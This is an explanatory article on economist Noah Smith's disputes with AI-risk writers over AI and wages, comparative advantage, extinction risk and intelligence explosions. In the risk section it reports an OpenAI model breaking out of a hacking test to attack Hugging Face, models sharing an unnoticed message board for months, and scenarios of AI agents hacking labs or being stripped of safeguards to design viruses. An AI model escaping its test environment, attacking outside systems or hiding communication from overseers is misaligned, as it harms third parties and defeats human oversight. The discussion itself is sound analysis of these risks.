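# Noah Smith's disputes with AI-risk and rationalist writers

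## Who the writers are and how they argue with one another

Noah Smith is an American economics writer who writes the newsletter Noahpinion. Since ChatGPT brought large language models to a wide public at the end of 2022, he has argued with writers who expect advanced AI to upend the economy or endanger humanity. These writers include Zvi Mowshowitz, Scott Alexander and Steve Newman, who each write a newsletter. The disputes concern jobs, human extinction, runaway AI progress, and the merits of effective altruism and the AI-safety movement.

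### The writers

Smith studied physics in college, took a PhD in economics at the University of Michigan and taught finance at Stony Brook University. He then wrote a column for Bloomberg Opinion, which he left in late 2021 to blog full time. Smith, in *So, what is Noahpinion anyway?*, calls the newsletter "explicitly a techno-optimist blog": he believes that innovation will matter more than most people realize and will usually, though not always, be good for the human race. His examples there are Covid vaccines and green energy, not AI. Liron Shapira, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, an early 2026 episode of his podcast Doom Debates, put the newsletter's subscribers at 441,000. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI brings about a catastrophe.)

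Smith lives in San Francisco and knows many of the people whose views he disputes. "I hang out with a lot of people in the AI world," he wrote in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). In that post he set out to answer the belief that AI will impoverish workers, which he had heard from engineers, founders and venture capitalists he knew and did not attribute to any published text. In December 2025 he wrote a post on AI safety because some people who work in the field had drawn him into a discussion at a Christmas party. He also announced, in the title of *Roundup #90*, that he was joining a Japanese venture-capital firm.

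Smith is optimistic about AI, with a large exception for what people might do with it. In his introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), a guest post by the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, he wrote that the AI of 2040 would look godlike with or without runaway progress before then. He thinks such an AI would probably live at peace with people. He is more afraid of a person giving orders to a powerful and obedient AI. He told Shapira that he put the risk of extinction or civilizational collapse from that source at roughly ten percent, with an engineered virus as the most likely weapon. He is also less sure about AI's effect on work than his headlines suggest. In *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*, an Empiricrafting podcast interview from early 2026, he said he was "pretty uncertain" about employment, and optimistic about living standards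 only as long as human society keeps control of what AI produces.

Mowshowitz writes Don't Worry About the Vase, a newsletter of five or more long posts a week that is nearly a running chronicle of the field. In *Pick Your Poison*, an interview with Nathan Labenz recorded in August 2026 for the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he disagreed with Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, who had written that "even moderate prudence" would probably make things go extraordinarily well. Mowshowitz thinks good odds require much more than that. He thinks that without international cooperation on a nearly unprecedented scale, the odds of disaster stay large even if people do everything else basically right. He supports pacing the frontier, or deliberately slowing the development of the most capable AI so that safety work can keep up. He doesn't oppose everyday use of AI, and has an AI model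 check his finished posts for errors.

Alexander is the author of the blogs Slate Star Codex and Astral Codex Ten. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, he and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI in 2024, discussed AI 2027, their month-by-month scenario of runaway AI progress. His own estimates span more years than the 2027 in the title implies. He listed them in *My AI Opinions* in June 2026, after what he called a minor spat with someone who had misread him. He gives AI a 25 percent chance of being able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. At the current level of corporate effort on safety, he sees a 20 percent chance that the first AIs humanity can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they do not eliminate it, he sees a 30 percent chance that humanity's prospects are permanently curtailed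 in some other way, such as by a dictatorship that controls the AI.

Newman writes Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI. In a reply to readers there, he expected a "complicated, bumpy ride" in which AI is clearly superior at some tasks and hopeless at others, with a messy set of tasks in between. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, he considered a later future in which AI outdoes people at everything. He doubted that any natural limit on the supply of AI would protect workers then, and he worried about how wealth would be shared. Mowshowitz and Alexander are AI-risk writers in the full sense, since both hold that advanced AI could cause extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Newman's exchange with Smith was about employment, and they agreed on a good deal.

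### Rationalists, effective altruists and their vocabulary

The rationalists are a community that formed around Alexander's blogs and LessWrong, a discussion site that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. They share an interest in sound reasoning, and many of them are also interested in the danger of advanced AI. They like to state their beliefs as probabilities, revise them in public and bet on them. When Smith raised his estimate of the danger, Shapira congratulated him before asking anything about it, and explained that rationalists celebrate people who change their minds.

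The comments under Alexander's list on Astral Codex Ten include an example of the betting habit. One reader reasoned that a 25 percent chance of such capable AI by 2027 ought to mean collapsing employment in knowledge fields by the end of that year, and offered Alexander a bet at matching odds, in which Alexander would lose $1,000 or gain $3,000. Others objected that Alexander had forecast what AI could do separately from how long employers would take to use it. He gives only a 25 percent chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of becoming capable of 90 percent of them. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a one in sixteen chance, or about 6 percent, of that much replacement by 2030. This assumes that the speed of adoption doesn't depend on the date of the breakthrough, and it leaves out futures in which the breakthrough comes a little later and spreads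 faster, so the figure implied by his list may be somewhat higher, though the objection to the bet still holds.

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Its members give to causes such as global health, and the movement is a major funder of AI-safety work. Many people belong to both EA and the rationalist community around LessWrong, and the two groups share websites, arguments and friends, though some people belong to only one. Smith tends to treat them as one group, as when he spoke to Empiricrafting of "EA people on Less Wrong" who expect a "god machine" to emerge tomorrow.

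In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), Dan Williams described more carefully what many people in the two communities, and in AI generally, have come to believe. They expect AI to do most of the work of building better AI within a few years. They think the resulting feedback will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans, and that those systems will transform the world soon after they arrive. People can belong to either community without believing this. For example, the person who posted economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *What About The Horses?* (2025) on the Effective Altruism Forum added a note offering bets of up to $10,000 against short AI timelines.

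Much of the dispute depends on a few terms that the writers use differently. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially every task a person can. Alexander sets a lower threshold, 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. Some of his readers thought this too low to resolve any question about employment, because the remaining tenth might hold the bottlenecks that make human workers more valuable. In his argument about jobs, Smith goes further than either definition and assumes that AI is better than humans at every conceivable task. When a reader brought up awkward cases that AI might still get wrong, Newman had to remind the reader that, under Smith's assumption, AI has already mastered them.

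Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. Alexander sets a related mark at AI "obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields". Different systems could meet it together, with one surpassing Einstein in physics and another surpassing Mozart in music. He gives even odds that this will happen within four years of AI reaching his 90 percent threshold for jobs. He gives the same odds that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs within ten years, so he thinks superhuman AI will probably arrive before offices have finished adopting human-level AI.

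Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend. Mowshowitz and Labenz discussed a failure of alignment at OpenAI on The Cognitive Revolution. During a test of its hacking skills, a model broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mowshowitz counts the attempt itself as the failure, even though better security might have stopped it. He also argues that alignment would not be enough. If the chance of aligned AI is 95 percent, he says, the chance of doom is at least 5 percent and could be much higher, because superintelligences that faithfully serve competing owners might still leave ordinary people with nothing.

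Compute is the computing power needed to train and run AI, which in practice means chips and the electricity to power them. Every use of an AI system takes some compute, and the supply at any moment is limited. Smith bases his argument about jobs on that scarcity. Alexander expects a world shortage of compute around 2028 and lists it among the reasons AGI might come later than he thinks. Mowshowitz would make compute scarce deliberately, by limiting how much of it companies may use for training runs and for models they have not released.

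### How the exchanges take place

Most of the argument happens in newsletter posts. Smith writes about five a week for general readers, usually three free and two for paying subscribers. Mowshowitz often quotes other writers and answers them passage by passage, so one post may deal with dozens of people. Readers can easily see which claims he has addressed, but the method works less well for arguments whose parts depend on one another, as in Smith's jobs post, where the second half limits the claims of the first.

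Newman and Smith used the same method by email. Newman had written on his blog that he would like to hear from Smith, mutual acquaintances passed this on, and Newman emailed him on 21 March 2024. In his fullest reply, Smith copied out five passages from Newman and answered each underneath, one of them with just "Yep." Newman then wrote a four-point statement of what he thought they agreed on and asked Smith to confirm it. Smith did, with one qualification, and also gave Newman permission to publish the correspondence.

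The writers sometimes change their posts in response to comments. Smith extended his jobs post to answer a reader, Johannes Hoefler, who had asked how much of the argument would still hold once AI became exponentially cheaper. Posts on X, formerly Twitter, usually appear in the longer pieces as quotations or as prompts for a response. Smith illustrated the hopeful scenario in his jobs post with an X post by Shapira, who later debated him on the same question.

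On podcasts, the writers have to answer follow-up questions on the spot. Shapira has hosted Smith twice, and Labenz has interviewed Smith as well as Mowshowitz, who has appeared eleven times. Smith thought a blog post was better than a conversation for explaining comparative advantage, the economic principle behind his argument about jobs. The transcripts need some care, since The Cognitive Revolution generates its own automatically and warns that they may get words wrong or misidentify speakers.

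Paywalls and private conversations leave gaps in the record. For readers without a subscription, Smith's 2024 jobs post ends after an example about a venture capitalist and his secretary, before he discusses compute or the conditions attached to his claim. In 2026 he reposted the text for free as Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, with a new opening in which he complained that most people had read the post as a guarantee of jobs. The repost is therefore the version to judge him by, though its opening is his later interpretation. Most of his December 2025 post on AI safety is also paywalled, but he summarized its main claim in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, writing that superintelligence would probably coexist peacefully with humanity.

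Newman's published emails do not include Smith's comments in a shared document, although Smith had offered those too. Smith's debate with Naam before the guest post was private. Readers know some replies mainly through other people's accounts. A commenter on Newman's blog alludes to Smith's response to Mowshowitz without quoting it, and Tabarrok, who made a similar argument about wages, condensed Mowshowitz's answer to him into part of a sentence. An opponent's paraphrase is weaker evidence of someone's views than a post or a transcript.

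### Main exchanges, 2022–2026

- **December 2022:** Smith and Roon, an OpenAI engineer, publish a joint post on the future of work.
- **Early 2023:** Smith publishes a post on whether large language models could destroy the human race.
- **17 March 2024:** Smith publishes *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*.
- **March 2024:** Newman answers the jobs post on his blog.
- **21–28 March 2024:** Newman and Smith discuss it by email.
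- **6 February 2025:** Tabarrok publishes *What About The Horses?*, taking up replies from Mowshowitz and others.
- **December 2025:** Smith writes on AI safety and debates Shapira for the first time.
- **Early 2026:** Smith publishes *Updated thoughts on AI risk* and returns to Shapira's podcast.
- **2026:** Smith reposts the jobs post with clarifications.
- **11 June 2026:** Alexander publishes *My AI Opinions*.
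- **4 August 2026:** Mowshowitz and Labenz record *Pick Your Poison*.
- **27 September 2026:** Smith publishes Naam's guest post on the intelligence explosion.
- **20 November 2026:** Smith publishes *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

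## Whether people keep well-paid jobs when AI is better at everything

In a Noahpinion post of 17 March 2024, Smith argued that most people might still have good jobs even if AI became better than people at every task. The technologists he knew expected instead that, as AI took over more tasks, workers would crowd into the few that remained and bid down one another's pay. Smith first pointed to history. After inflation, the median American earned about 50 percent more in 2022 than in 1974, and over the centuries people seem to have found new tasks faster than machines have taken old ones. But that record offers little comfort if AI can do the new tasks too, so he turned to comparative advantage, a principle from the theory of international trade.

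### The argument from comparative advantage

A producer has an absolute advantage (which Smith also calls a "competitive advantage") at a task if it does the task better than others. It has a comparative advantage if it does the task at a lower opportunity cost, meaning it gives up less value elsewhere. Someone who is worse than everybody at everything still has a comparative advantage in something. Smith's first illustration, which comes from Paul Samuelson via Greg Mankiw's economics textbook, is a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary. He hires the secretary anyway, because typing would take time away from his deals.

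This only works because the capitalist has limited hours in a day. If he could copy himself, a copy would do the typing. Smith calls a limit that applies to one producer but not another a "producer-specific constraint." He thinks compute is that constraint for AI, since human brains and muscles don't use it.

He then gives an example in which one unit of compute (he calls it a gigaflop) can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in a one-hour appointment, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. The AI is five times as productive as the human doctor, but using it for medicine means giving up $2,000 of engineering. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus whatever the human can make at something else, which Smith takes to be much less than $200. The owner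 of the compute is therefore better off leaving medicine to the human.

Smith thought her pay might even rise. If AI raised output per person to $10 million a year, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 to see a doctor.

### What the doctor's wage depends on

The example assumes that there is always engineering work worth $2,000 for the next unit of compute to do. If so, a unit will sell for close to $2,000; otherwise it will sell for less. That price limits what the doctor can earn. Neither Smith nor his critics calculate the limit, but it follows from his figures. An hour of the doctor's work accomplishes a fifth as much doctoring as a unit of compute, so no employer will pay more for the hour than a fifth of the unit's price, or more than the $200 the hour is worth.

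| Price of a unit of compute | A fifth of that price | Most an employer would pay for the doctor's hour |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $100 | $20 | $20 |

The doctor is equally skilled in every row, and someone would always hire her at some wage, but that wage falls by nine-tenths between the second row and the third. A $20 wage wouldn't necessarily mean poverty, because the cheap AI that keeps it low would also make many goods cheaper. Prices would fall less for food, housing and fuel, which depend on land and energy that AI's owners may also want.

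### Whether compute stays expensive

The reader Johannes Hoefler found the argument's weak point when he asked what would remain of it if AI became exponentially cheaper. Smith replied in an update to the Noahpinion post that no amount of abundance makes comparative advantage irrelevant. He argued that more AI makes society richer, a richer society spends more on the things AI does best, and that spending raises the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else.

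Smith is right that comparative advantage holds however abundant AI becomes. But his conclusion that people keep well-paid jobs requires the opportunity cost of using AI to stay high, and it may not. Once AI has done all the engineering worth $2,000, the next unit of compute goes to work worth $1,500, and later units go to work worth still less. When there is enough compute for medicine too, AI sees the patients unless the doctor accepts a fifth of the going price. Growing wealth raises the opportunity cost, as Smith says. Which effect is larger depends on how fast demand and supply grow, which can't be derived from comparative advantage.

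Mowshowitz made the case for cheap compute within days, in *AI #56* (2024), an issue of his weekly survey of AI news. He accepted the principle and thought it worth learning, but saw nothing that would limit the number of AIs the way the hours in a day limit the capitalist. He put the current price of a gigaflop at about three cents, which by the calculation above would cap the doctor's wage at a little over half a cent an hour.

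That comparison is unfair to Smith, because he uses "gigaflop" only as a label. A real gigaflop is far too little computation to run an AI doctor for an hour. Mowshowitz also gave the price of GPT-4, then a leading model, as $60 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). An hour of speech at 150 words a minute is 9,000 words, or roughly 12,000 tokens, which would have cost 72 cents, not counting the charge for input text. GPT-4 could not replace a doctor, but an AI five times as good as a doctor, at the same price, would limit a human doctor's wage to about 14 cents an hour.

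Mowshowitz concluded that people would keep good wages only if compute became many orders of magnitude more expensive, so expensive that most people couldn't afford a phone. He expected it to get cheaper, because algorithms and chips improve every year and, in the future Smith imagined, AI would do the improving. He allowed that a hard limit, caused by a shortage of chips or energy or imposed by a government, could "bail us out". He accepted Smith's outcome as a theoretical possibility but called it absurd as a baseline expectation.

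Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* defends Smith on this point, arguing that as the unit cost of compute falls, total demand rises faster, and new uses keep compute scarce relative to human labor. This may well be true of total demand, but wages depend on the price per unit. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper and buyers want fifty times as much. Every chip is in use and spending has risen fivefold, but the most an employer would pay a human competing with AI has fallen by 90 percent.

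By Mowshowitz's account in *AI #57* (2024), Smith replied to him a week later in a thread on X, mostly objecting that the criticism was too aggressive in tone. Smith gave a more useful answer to *The New York Times*, apparently for the Peter Coy newsletter that appears in MIT's *Will A.I. Take All Our Jobs?* (2024). He said the future of human work depends on whether AI is allowed to consume all the available energy. If it isn't, he said, comparative advantage is "in full effect", and the only regulation needed is "a limit on the fraction of energy that can go to data centers".

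Mowshowitz conceded that he and Smith were "centrally in agreement", at least on principle. He still thought it was a bad plan, because governments would have to raise the price of compute by orders of magnitude and hold it there worldwide, which would make many useful things much more expensive. He preferred to limit the size of training runs so that nobody builds AGI, a policy he also wanted because of the danger of losing control of such a system.

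Another weakness of an energy limit as a protection for wages is that chips keep getting more efficient, so a fixed supply of electricity runs more AI each year. Nvidia was claiming a 25-fold gain in power efficiency for its new Blackwell chips, when grouped together, in the week that Mowshowitz first replied. Smith's limit would reserve some energy for people to live on, but governments would probably have to tighten it repeatedly to keep compute expensive too.

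### Low wages, horses and the price of energy

Even if everyone can find some work, the pay may be too low to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that no law of economics guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them, or pay above any particular threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, writing in *AI #56* that if AI can do every job, including the new ones, wages will collapse for many people or for everyone, "likely below sustenance levels". Tabarrok reports that Mowshowitz expressed a similar view in 2025, this time in response to Tabarrok's own claim that AGI would not make human labor worthless. Smith never claimed that comparative advantage sets a minimum wage, and he headed the second half of his post with a warning that "possible" doesn't mean "guaranteed".

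Horses are the usual example of what could go wrong. They had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers still collapsed once motor vehicles arrived. Smith raised this example himself in the Noahpinion post, calling it the scariest limitation on a list by the economist Tyler Cowen. He explained that horse feed had become cheaper over time, but horses also needed urban land for stables and people to look after them, and owners could make more money by using that land and labor in other ways. Mowshowitz answered that people also take a great deal of space, money, food and effort to raise and maintain.

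Smith thinks people and AI would compete for energy, which both need, unlike compute, which only AI needs. If more energy could always be turned into more compute, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings" to run more AI. AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until most people couldn't afford fuel or food. He noted that markets have done something like this before with the Colorado River, where farm businesses use most of the water and sometimes leave nearby households short. This passage was in the post from the start, but Mowshowitz didn't address it in his first reply, where he accused Smith of treating comparative advantage as a reason not to worry.

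Smith had two reasons to think that people would not end up like horses. The first was political: most governments would limit AI's use of resources, or tax its owners, before they let their citizens starve. The second was that energy might not be the main bottleneck for compute. Under a rule of thumb called Rock's Law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over time, so Smith inferred that something else must be making compute expensive to build, and that people don't compete with chipmakers for it. If so, people might prosper without government help.

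### The emails with Newman

Newman went straight to this second reason in his emails. He asked Smith to imagine a planetary overlord who cares only about material wealth. Newman agreed that compute is always scarce in the short run, but argued that over a longer period the overlord can make more of it by using farmland for solar power, turning building materials into robots and setting farm machines to clear ground for chip factories. Since the investment would soon pay for itself, he asked why the overlord would forgo it to feed and house less efficient human workers.

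Smith compared this to a classic textbook case in which one person is born owning everything and everyone else starves. Economists would still call the result efficient, because nobody can gain without the owner losing. He repeated that his argument needs a producer-specific constraint. He said he didn't know whether investors would in practice keep turning resources into compute, because "that depends on technological considerations." Newman also doubted that Rock's Law would stop the expansion, because companies would presumably keep building the previous type of factory if the newest type became too expensive. Smith replied "Yep" to this passage, which conceded a good deal because Rock's Law was his main evidence that people might not need government protection.

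He had a remedy, though. A limit on the electricity that data centers use would stop AI from crowding people out, and governments wouldn't need a host of separate rules to protect jobs. Alternatively, a government could nationalize natural resources and pay the proceeds to the public, as Alaska does through its Permanent Fund. Smith thought that this would be easier than collective ownership of AI and would come to the same thing in the long run. Newman then drew up the four points:

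1. If some natural constraint limits people's ability to keep putting resources into more AI, comparative advantage applies and people should have plenty of work.
2. An artificial constraint, such as a limit on energy for data centers, would have the same result.
3. Governments could instead distribute wealth, for example by nationalizing natural resources. People might not find conventional jobs, but they wouldn't need them.
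4. If none of this happens, some part of the population, possibly a large part, will be impoverished. This should be quite avoidable by means of the first three.

Smith replied "Sounds right to me!" on 28 March. He added that the fourth outcome also requires AI to replace all human skills. If people keep even some skills that AI lacks, they would remain valuable without any of the three protections. Newman agreed and called the point important.

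Smith and Newman agreed about what would follow from each condition but left open which one will hold. Newman told Smith he didn't expect a serious natural constraint, and Smith, who had said he didn't know, didn't try to change his mind. Their position differs considerably from the title of Smith's post, because without such a constraint good jobs depend on a political decision to limit AI, and under the third point people could live well with no jobs at all.

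### Korinek and Suh's model

Smith's added condition matters a great deal in a formal model he recommended to readers, from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. As he explains it in the Noahpinion post, machines complement workers as long as a few tasks remain that only people can do. More machines make the remaining human work more valuable, and wages can rise without limit. When machines take over the last task, people abruptly become a poor substitute for them. Wages suddenly fall a long way because skilled workers can no longer charge extra for their skills. Smith stresses that wages fall only partway and that people never become obsolete.

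Korinek and Suh's abstract, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #56*, supports most of this. Wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, but they collapse if automation becomes complete and there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do. Scarce resources may make the decline worse, as Smith also reports. But Smith says the collapse is partial, while Korinek and Suh write only that "wages collapse". Smith also puts the drop at the very end of the process, whereas Korinek and Suh warn that wages may fall earlier if automation outpaces the accumulation of capital and makes labor too abundant.

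Mowshowitz thought the paper assumed its conclusion, because it treats AGI as a technology that automates existing tasks one at a time while the economy otherwise stays normal. Even on its own terms, the paper is strange support for a post in which Smith promises high pay, because wages in its model crash when AI can do everything, which is the situation Smith's argument is about.

### The 2026 repost

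In the Noahpinion preface to his 2026 repost, Smith wrote that he had claimed only that plentiful, well-paid jobs were possible, and that one reason to expect them would be a constraint on AI that doesn't apply to people. He now wrote that the real economic danger is that AI will "gobble up all the land and energy". Readers could therefore read the post as an argument for some limit on data centers, though perhaps not the hard cap Senator Bernie Sanders wanted.

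Much of this is fair. Smith did warn about energy in the 2024 post and did say that nothing is guaranteed, though both warnings were behind the Noahpinion paywall. He also proposed the data-center limit to Newman a week after the post appeared, not as an afterthought in 2026. Mowshowitz had less excuse for missing the energy passage, because he quoted from the paid half.

But the preface also makes the 2024 post sound more cautious than it was. Smith originally called good jobs for the vast majority "possible — perhaps even likely"; in the preface he calls them only "possible". The original post also didn't advocate limits on data centers. In it, he predicted that governments would step in if people's lives were at stake, and called it an open question whether they would need to. He told technologists to worry less about human obsolescence and more about inequality, painful changes of occupation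 and the chance that AI would come to own itself. His reasoning is the same in 2026, but he now puts the policy before the reassurance. This is an improvement, because his agreement with Newman had already made the reassurance depend largely on the policy.

Land and energy also came up in his Empiricrafting interview early that year, but there, according to the hosts' summary, they were among the things that keep digital intelligence from producing an explosion of physical output. If they also slow the building of data centers, they could be the natural constraint that Newman doubted.

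Compute will always be scarce in Smith's sense that people have to choose what to use it for. Whether it will be scarce enough to protect wages depends on how much it costs to have AI do an hour of a person's work, compared with what that person earns in an hour.

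## Whether AI could kill humanity or run away from human control

Smith's optimism about living standards depends on people keeping control of what AI produces, and AI-risk writers doubt that they will. He has been answering these writers since early 2023. Since then, he has become much more afraid of what people might do with AI, but his low estimate of the danger from superintelligence itself has hardly changed.

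### Chatbots in 2023

In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), Smith argued that large language models had no plausible way to end humanity. He listed the ways people could die out quickly, including nuclear war, bioweapons, mass suicide and extermination by robots, and considered whether a chatbot could cause each one. He thought only a very foolish government would let a chatbot's text launch its missiles. He accepted that a chatbot might teach terrorists to make a weapon, but said they could find the method themselves in the books and websites it had learned from. It might also talk people into destroying themselves, but cults and despots can do that too, so he thought the remedy was better safeguards on the weapons.

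Smith wrote that AGI might kill everyone if it ever existed, but he doubted that language models brought it any closer. One reader objected that people in AI safety were worried about how fast the field was moving and how hard the systems were to control, and that hardly any of them expected the current chatbots to kill people.

Smith also rejected a scenario, which Yudkowsky had partly sketched, where a group of AIs steals money from banks, poses as researchers to order proteins from a laboratory, and pays someone to release the resulting germ. He said language models couldn't use a banking system or disguise their internet address unless engineers built and trained them to. Within three years, companies were selling AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks with little supervision.

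### The argument from uncertainty

Smith returned to the subject on 15 December 2025 in *My thoughts on AI safety*. He wrote that what a superintelligence would do seems unknowable, and compared the question to ants asking five million years ago what humans would one day do to their anthills. He accepted that it might kill everyone, but wrote that nuclear weapons and synthetic biology might too, and that video games might entrance people so much that they stop having children. He argued that a species that refused every such risk would have stayed hunter-gatherers, and said he would rather see how far technology can go.

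He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He says its thesis is that nobody should ever invent superintelligent AI because it might kill us all. The book actually argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods will kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reason that companies grow AI systems through training and cannot choose what the systems end up wanting, so a superintelligence would almost certainly want something other than human welfare and would take the resources people need to live. Smith could dispute any of these steps, but his list of other risky inventions doesn't address them. The ban they want is also much narrower than a refusal of all dangerous technology, and would not have prevented farming.

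Alexander had objected in 2023 to a similar argument from uncertainty by Tyler Cowen, complaining that people go from "nobody can know what will happen" to "it will probably be fine", although the first doesn't support the second. Smith doesn't quite make this mistake, because he also considers the harm stagnation would do. But in his first debate with Shapira, also in December 2025, he put the risk of extinction at 0.1 percent. To justify such a low number, he would have to know a good deal about what goals a superintelligence would have.

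In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, on Noahpinion, Smith gave his main reason for not being very afraid. He wrote that an AI advanced enough to control the physical world would understand that peaceful coexistence is a better long-term bet than genocide. Smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful, and he "sort of" expects the same of smarter AI. Shapira disagreed with him about whether an AI that nobody had programmed to be good would make itself good, or at least harmless.

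Smith's evidence comes from humans, who share many instincts and usually have something to offer one another. A superintelligence might have neither of these reasons to cooperate. In the same post, Smith compares a robot takeover to what European settlers did to Native American civilization. This analogy also counts against him, because the settlers belonged to the richer society.

### The obedient genie

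In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, published on 13 February 2026, Smith (2026) told readers that they would be "sleeping next to a tiger" for the rest of their lives. When many asked what had changed his mind, he answered in Noahpinion that he had been in a bad mood because his pet rabbit was sick. He had always expected something posthuman to replace humanity eventually, and he still thought it would probably be on humanity's side. But he had also become much more worried about a catastrophe that would kill people before then.

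Smith blamed his earlier confidence on a "big miss", which was not seeing that computer code is also a language, and an easier one for AI to learn because the AI can check whether its code works. An AI that writes and runs software can do far more than talk. For example, it could disable the software in tractors and harvesters after most people had forgotten how to code. Smith ranked this below other dangers because many companies make AI, so people could probably use another system to repair the damage. He thought a robot uprising was further away, since AI would first have to run the mines, chip factories and robot plants without people.

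Smith's greatest fear was an engineered virus. He imagined a terrorist who removes the safeguards from a powerful AI and has it design a hundred viruses, each ten times as contagious as Covid, with a 90 percent fatality rate and a long period without symptoms. The AI then hacks into automated laboratories to make them. In the version he told Shapira in March, the terrorist is a teenager rejected by his high-school crush, and his agents set up a shell company and order the viruses by mail.

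This is close to the scenario Smith had rejected in 2023, which also involved a deceived laboratory and a deadly germ, but here a person wants the deaths. Shapira asked whether Yudkowsky deserved some credit for expecting AI agents. Smith said he thought less of Yudkowsky than before, because Yudkowsky's focus on superintelligence had made it harder to warn policymakers. This criticism concerns how Yudkowsky persuades people and doesn't count against his forecast.

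Smith had assumed that AI would start to pursue its own aims as it became more powerful. He was surprised by how long AI agents could work alone while still following a human's orders. He now expects AI to develop from a chatbot into a genie, and only later into a god. The genie would have enormous power but no stable aims of its own, so it would do what a murderous owner asked.

Smith told Shapira that he had previously put the risk of civilizational collapse at perhaps 1 percent, and that his estimates for a godlike superintelligence were "pretty much" unchanged. He now puts the risk of extinction or collapse caused by the genie at roughly 10 percent. The tenfold rise in the episode's title therefore fits the risk of collapse better than the risk of extinction, for which he gave no separate new figure.

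The figure is poorly supported. Smith got it partly by arguing with several AI models, which started at 1.5 percent, until he had "badgered" them up to ten. He pushed them in only one direction, so their agreement is weak evidence for it. He also cited a 2023 study in which forecasters' answers clustered around zero and around ten percent, and said people had better act as if the second group were right.

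People who work with viruses are less worried about his scenario. *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* quotes a reply to Smith from Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses computationally and develops AI for protein design. Abi Olvera, who was not answering Smith, reached a similar view from interviews with experienced biosecurity professionals. Her *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* reports that bioweapons are rare partly because they are hard to make and partly because they are bad weapons. The second reason wouldn't deter Smith's teenager, who wants to kill everyone including himself, but he would still face the difficulty of making one.

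Smith had some evidence that AI makes the work easier. He quoted a study in which OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent on a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, while virologists with PhDs averaged 22.1 percent in their own specialties. But good advice doesn't remove the need for experiments, a point he got from GPT-5.2 when he asked it about the risk. Smith says he is no expert in biology, and that proof that such viruses are very hard to engineer would lower his estimate.

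He also told Shapira that cases in which AI agents disobey reassure him, because an AI that sometimes refuses orders is less useful to a murderer, and because small disasters warn society before a big one. He compared this to fertilizer sales, which the American government began to watch closely only after the Oklahoma City bombing.

Events at OpenAI later partly tested this idea. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had for months trained models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board. The company discovered this only after the attack on Hugging Face. Many people then became far more alarmed, as Smith would have predicted. But nobody had noticed the warning for months, and an AI that is good at hiding its small failures might give no warning at all.

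Smith and Shapira ended up fairly close on policy. Smith said a ten percent risk was enough to justify "drastic action", and that policy should move in the same direction whether the risk was his ten percent or Shapira's fifty. He didn't know whether a pause in AI development was the right action. Nine days after the episode came out, Smith (2026) mocked AI companies in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* for telling customers that their product might kill them. By September, in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) was advising safety advocates on how to frighten skeptics and China.

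### How an intelligence explosion would work

How much time people have to prepare depends on how fast AI improves. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each machine would design a better one and human intelligence would be left far behind. AI researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement, or RSI. In the novels of Vernor Vinge, one of Smith's favorite writers, it makes AI godlike almost at once.

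AI can help improve itself without causing an explosion. Suppose one advance makes AI better by one unit, and the improved AI contributes *k* more units that people would not have found without it. Those lead to *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is less than 1, the gains shrink at each step and add up to 1/(1 − *k*). If *k* is more than 1, each gain is larger than the last and the total grows without limit.

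Naam estimated in his guest post that the current feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In this simplified model, that puts *k* between 0.1 and 0.2, so AI's help would turn one unit of progress into about 1.1 to 1.25 units. Naam still expects extremely rapid progress compared with other technologies, and he warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. His estimate describes the loop as it is now, and much of the disagreement is about whether *k* will rise sharply once AI can do the parts of research that people still do.

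### The argument from interest rates

Some economists look to financial markets for an answer. In their Empiricrafting interview with Smith, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin described an argument by the economist Basil Halperin. If people expected to be much richer soon, they would save less and borrow more today. If they expected to die soon, they would also save less. Either expectation would push up real interest rates (rates after inflation). Rates haven't soared, so investors must not expect either outcome.

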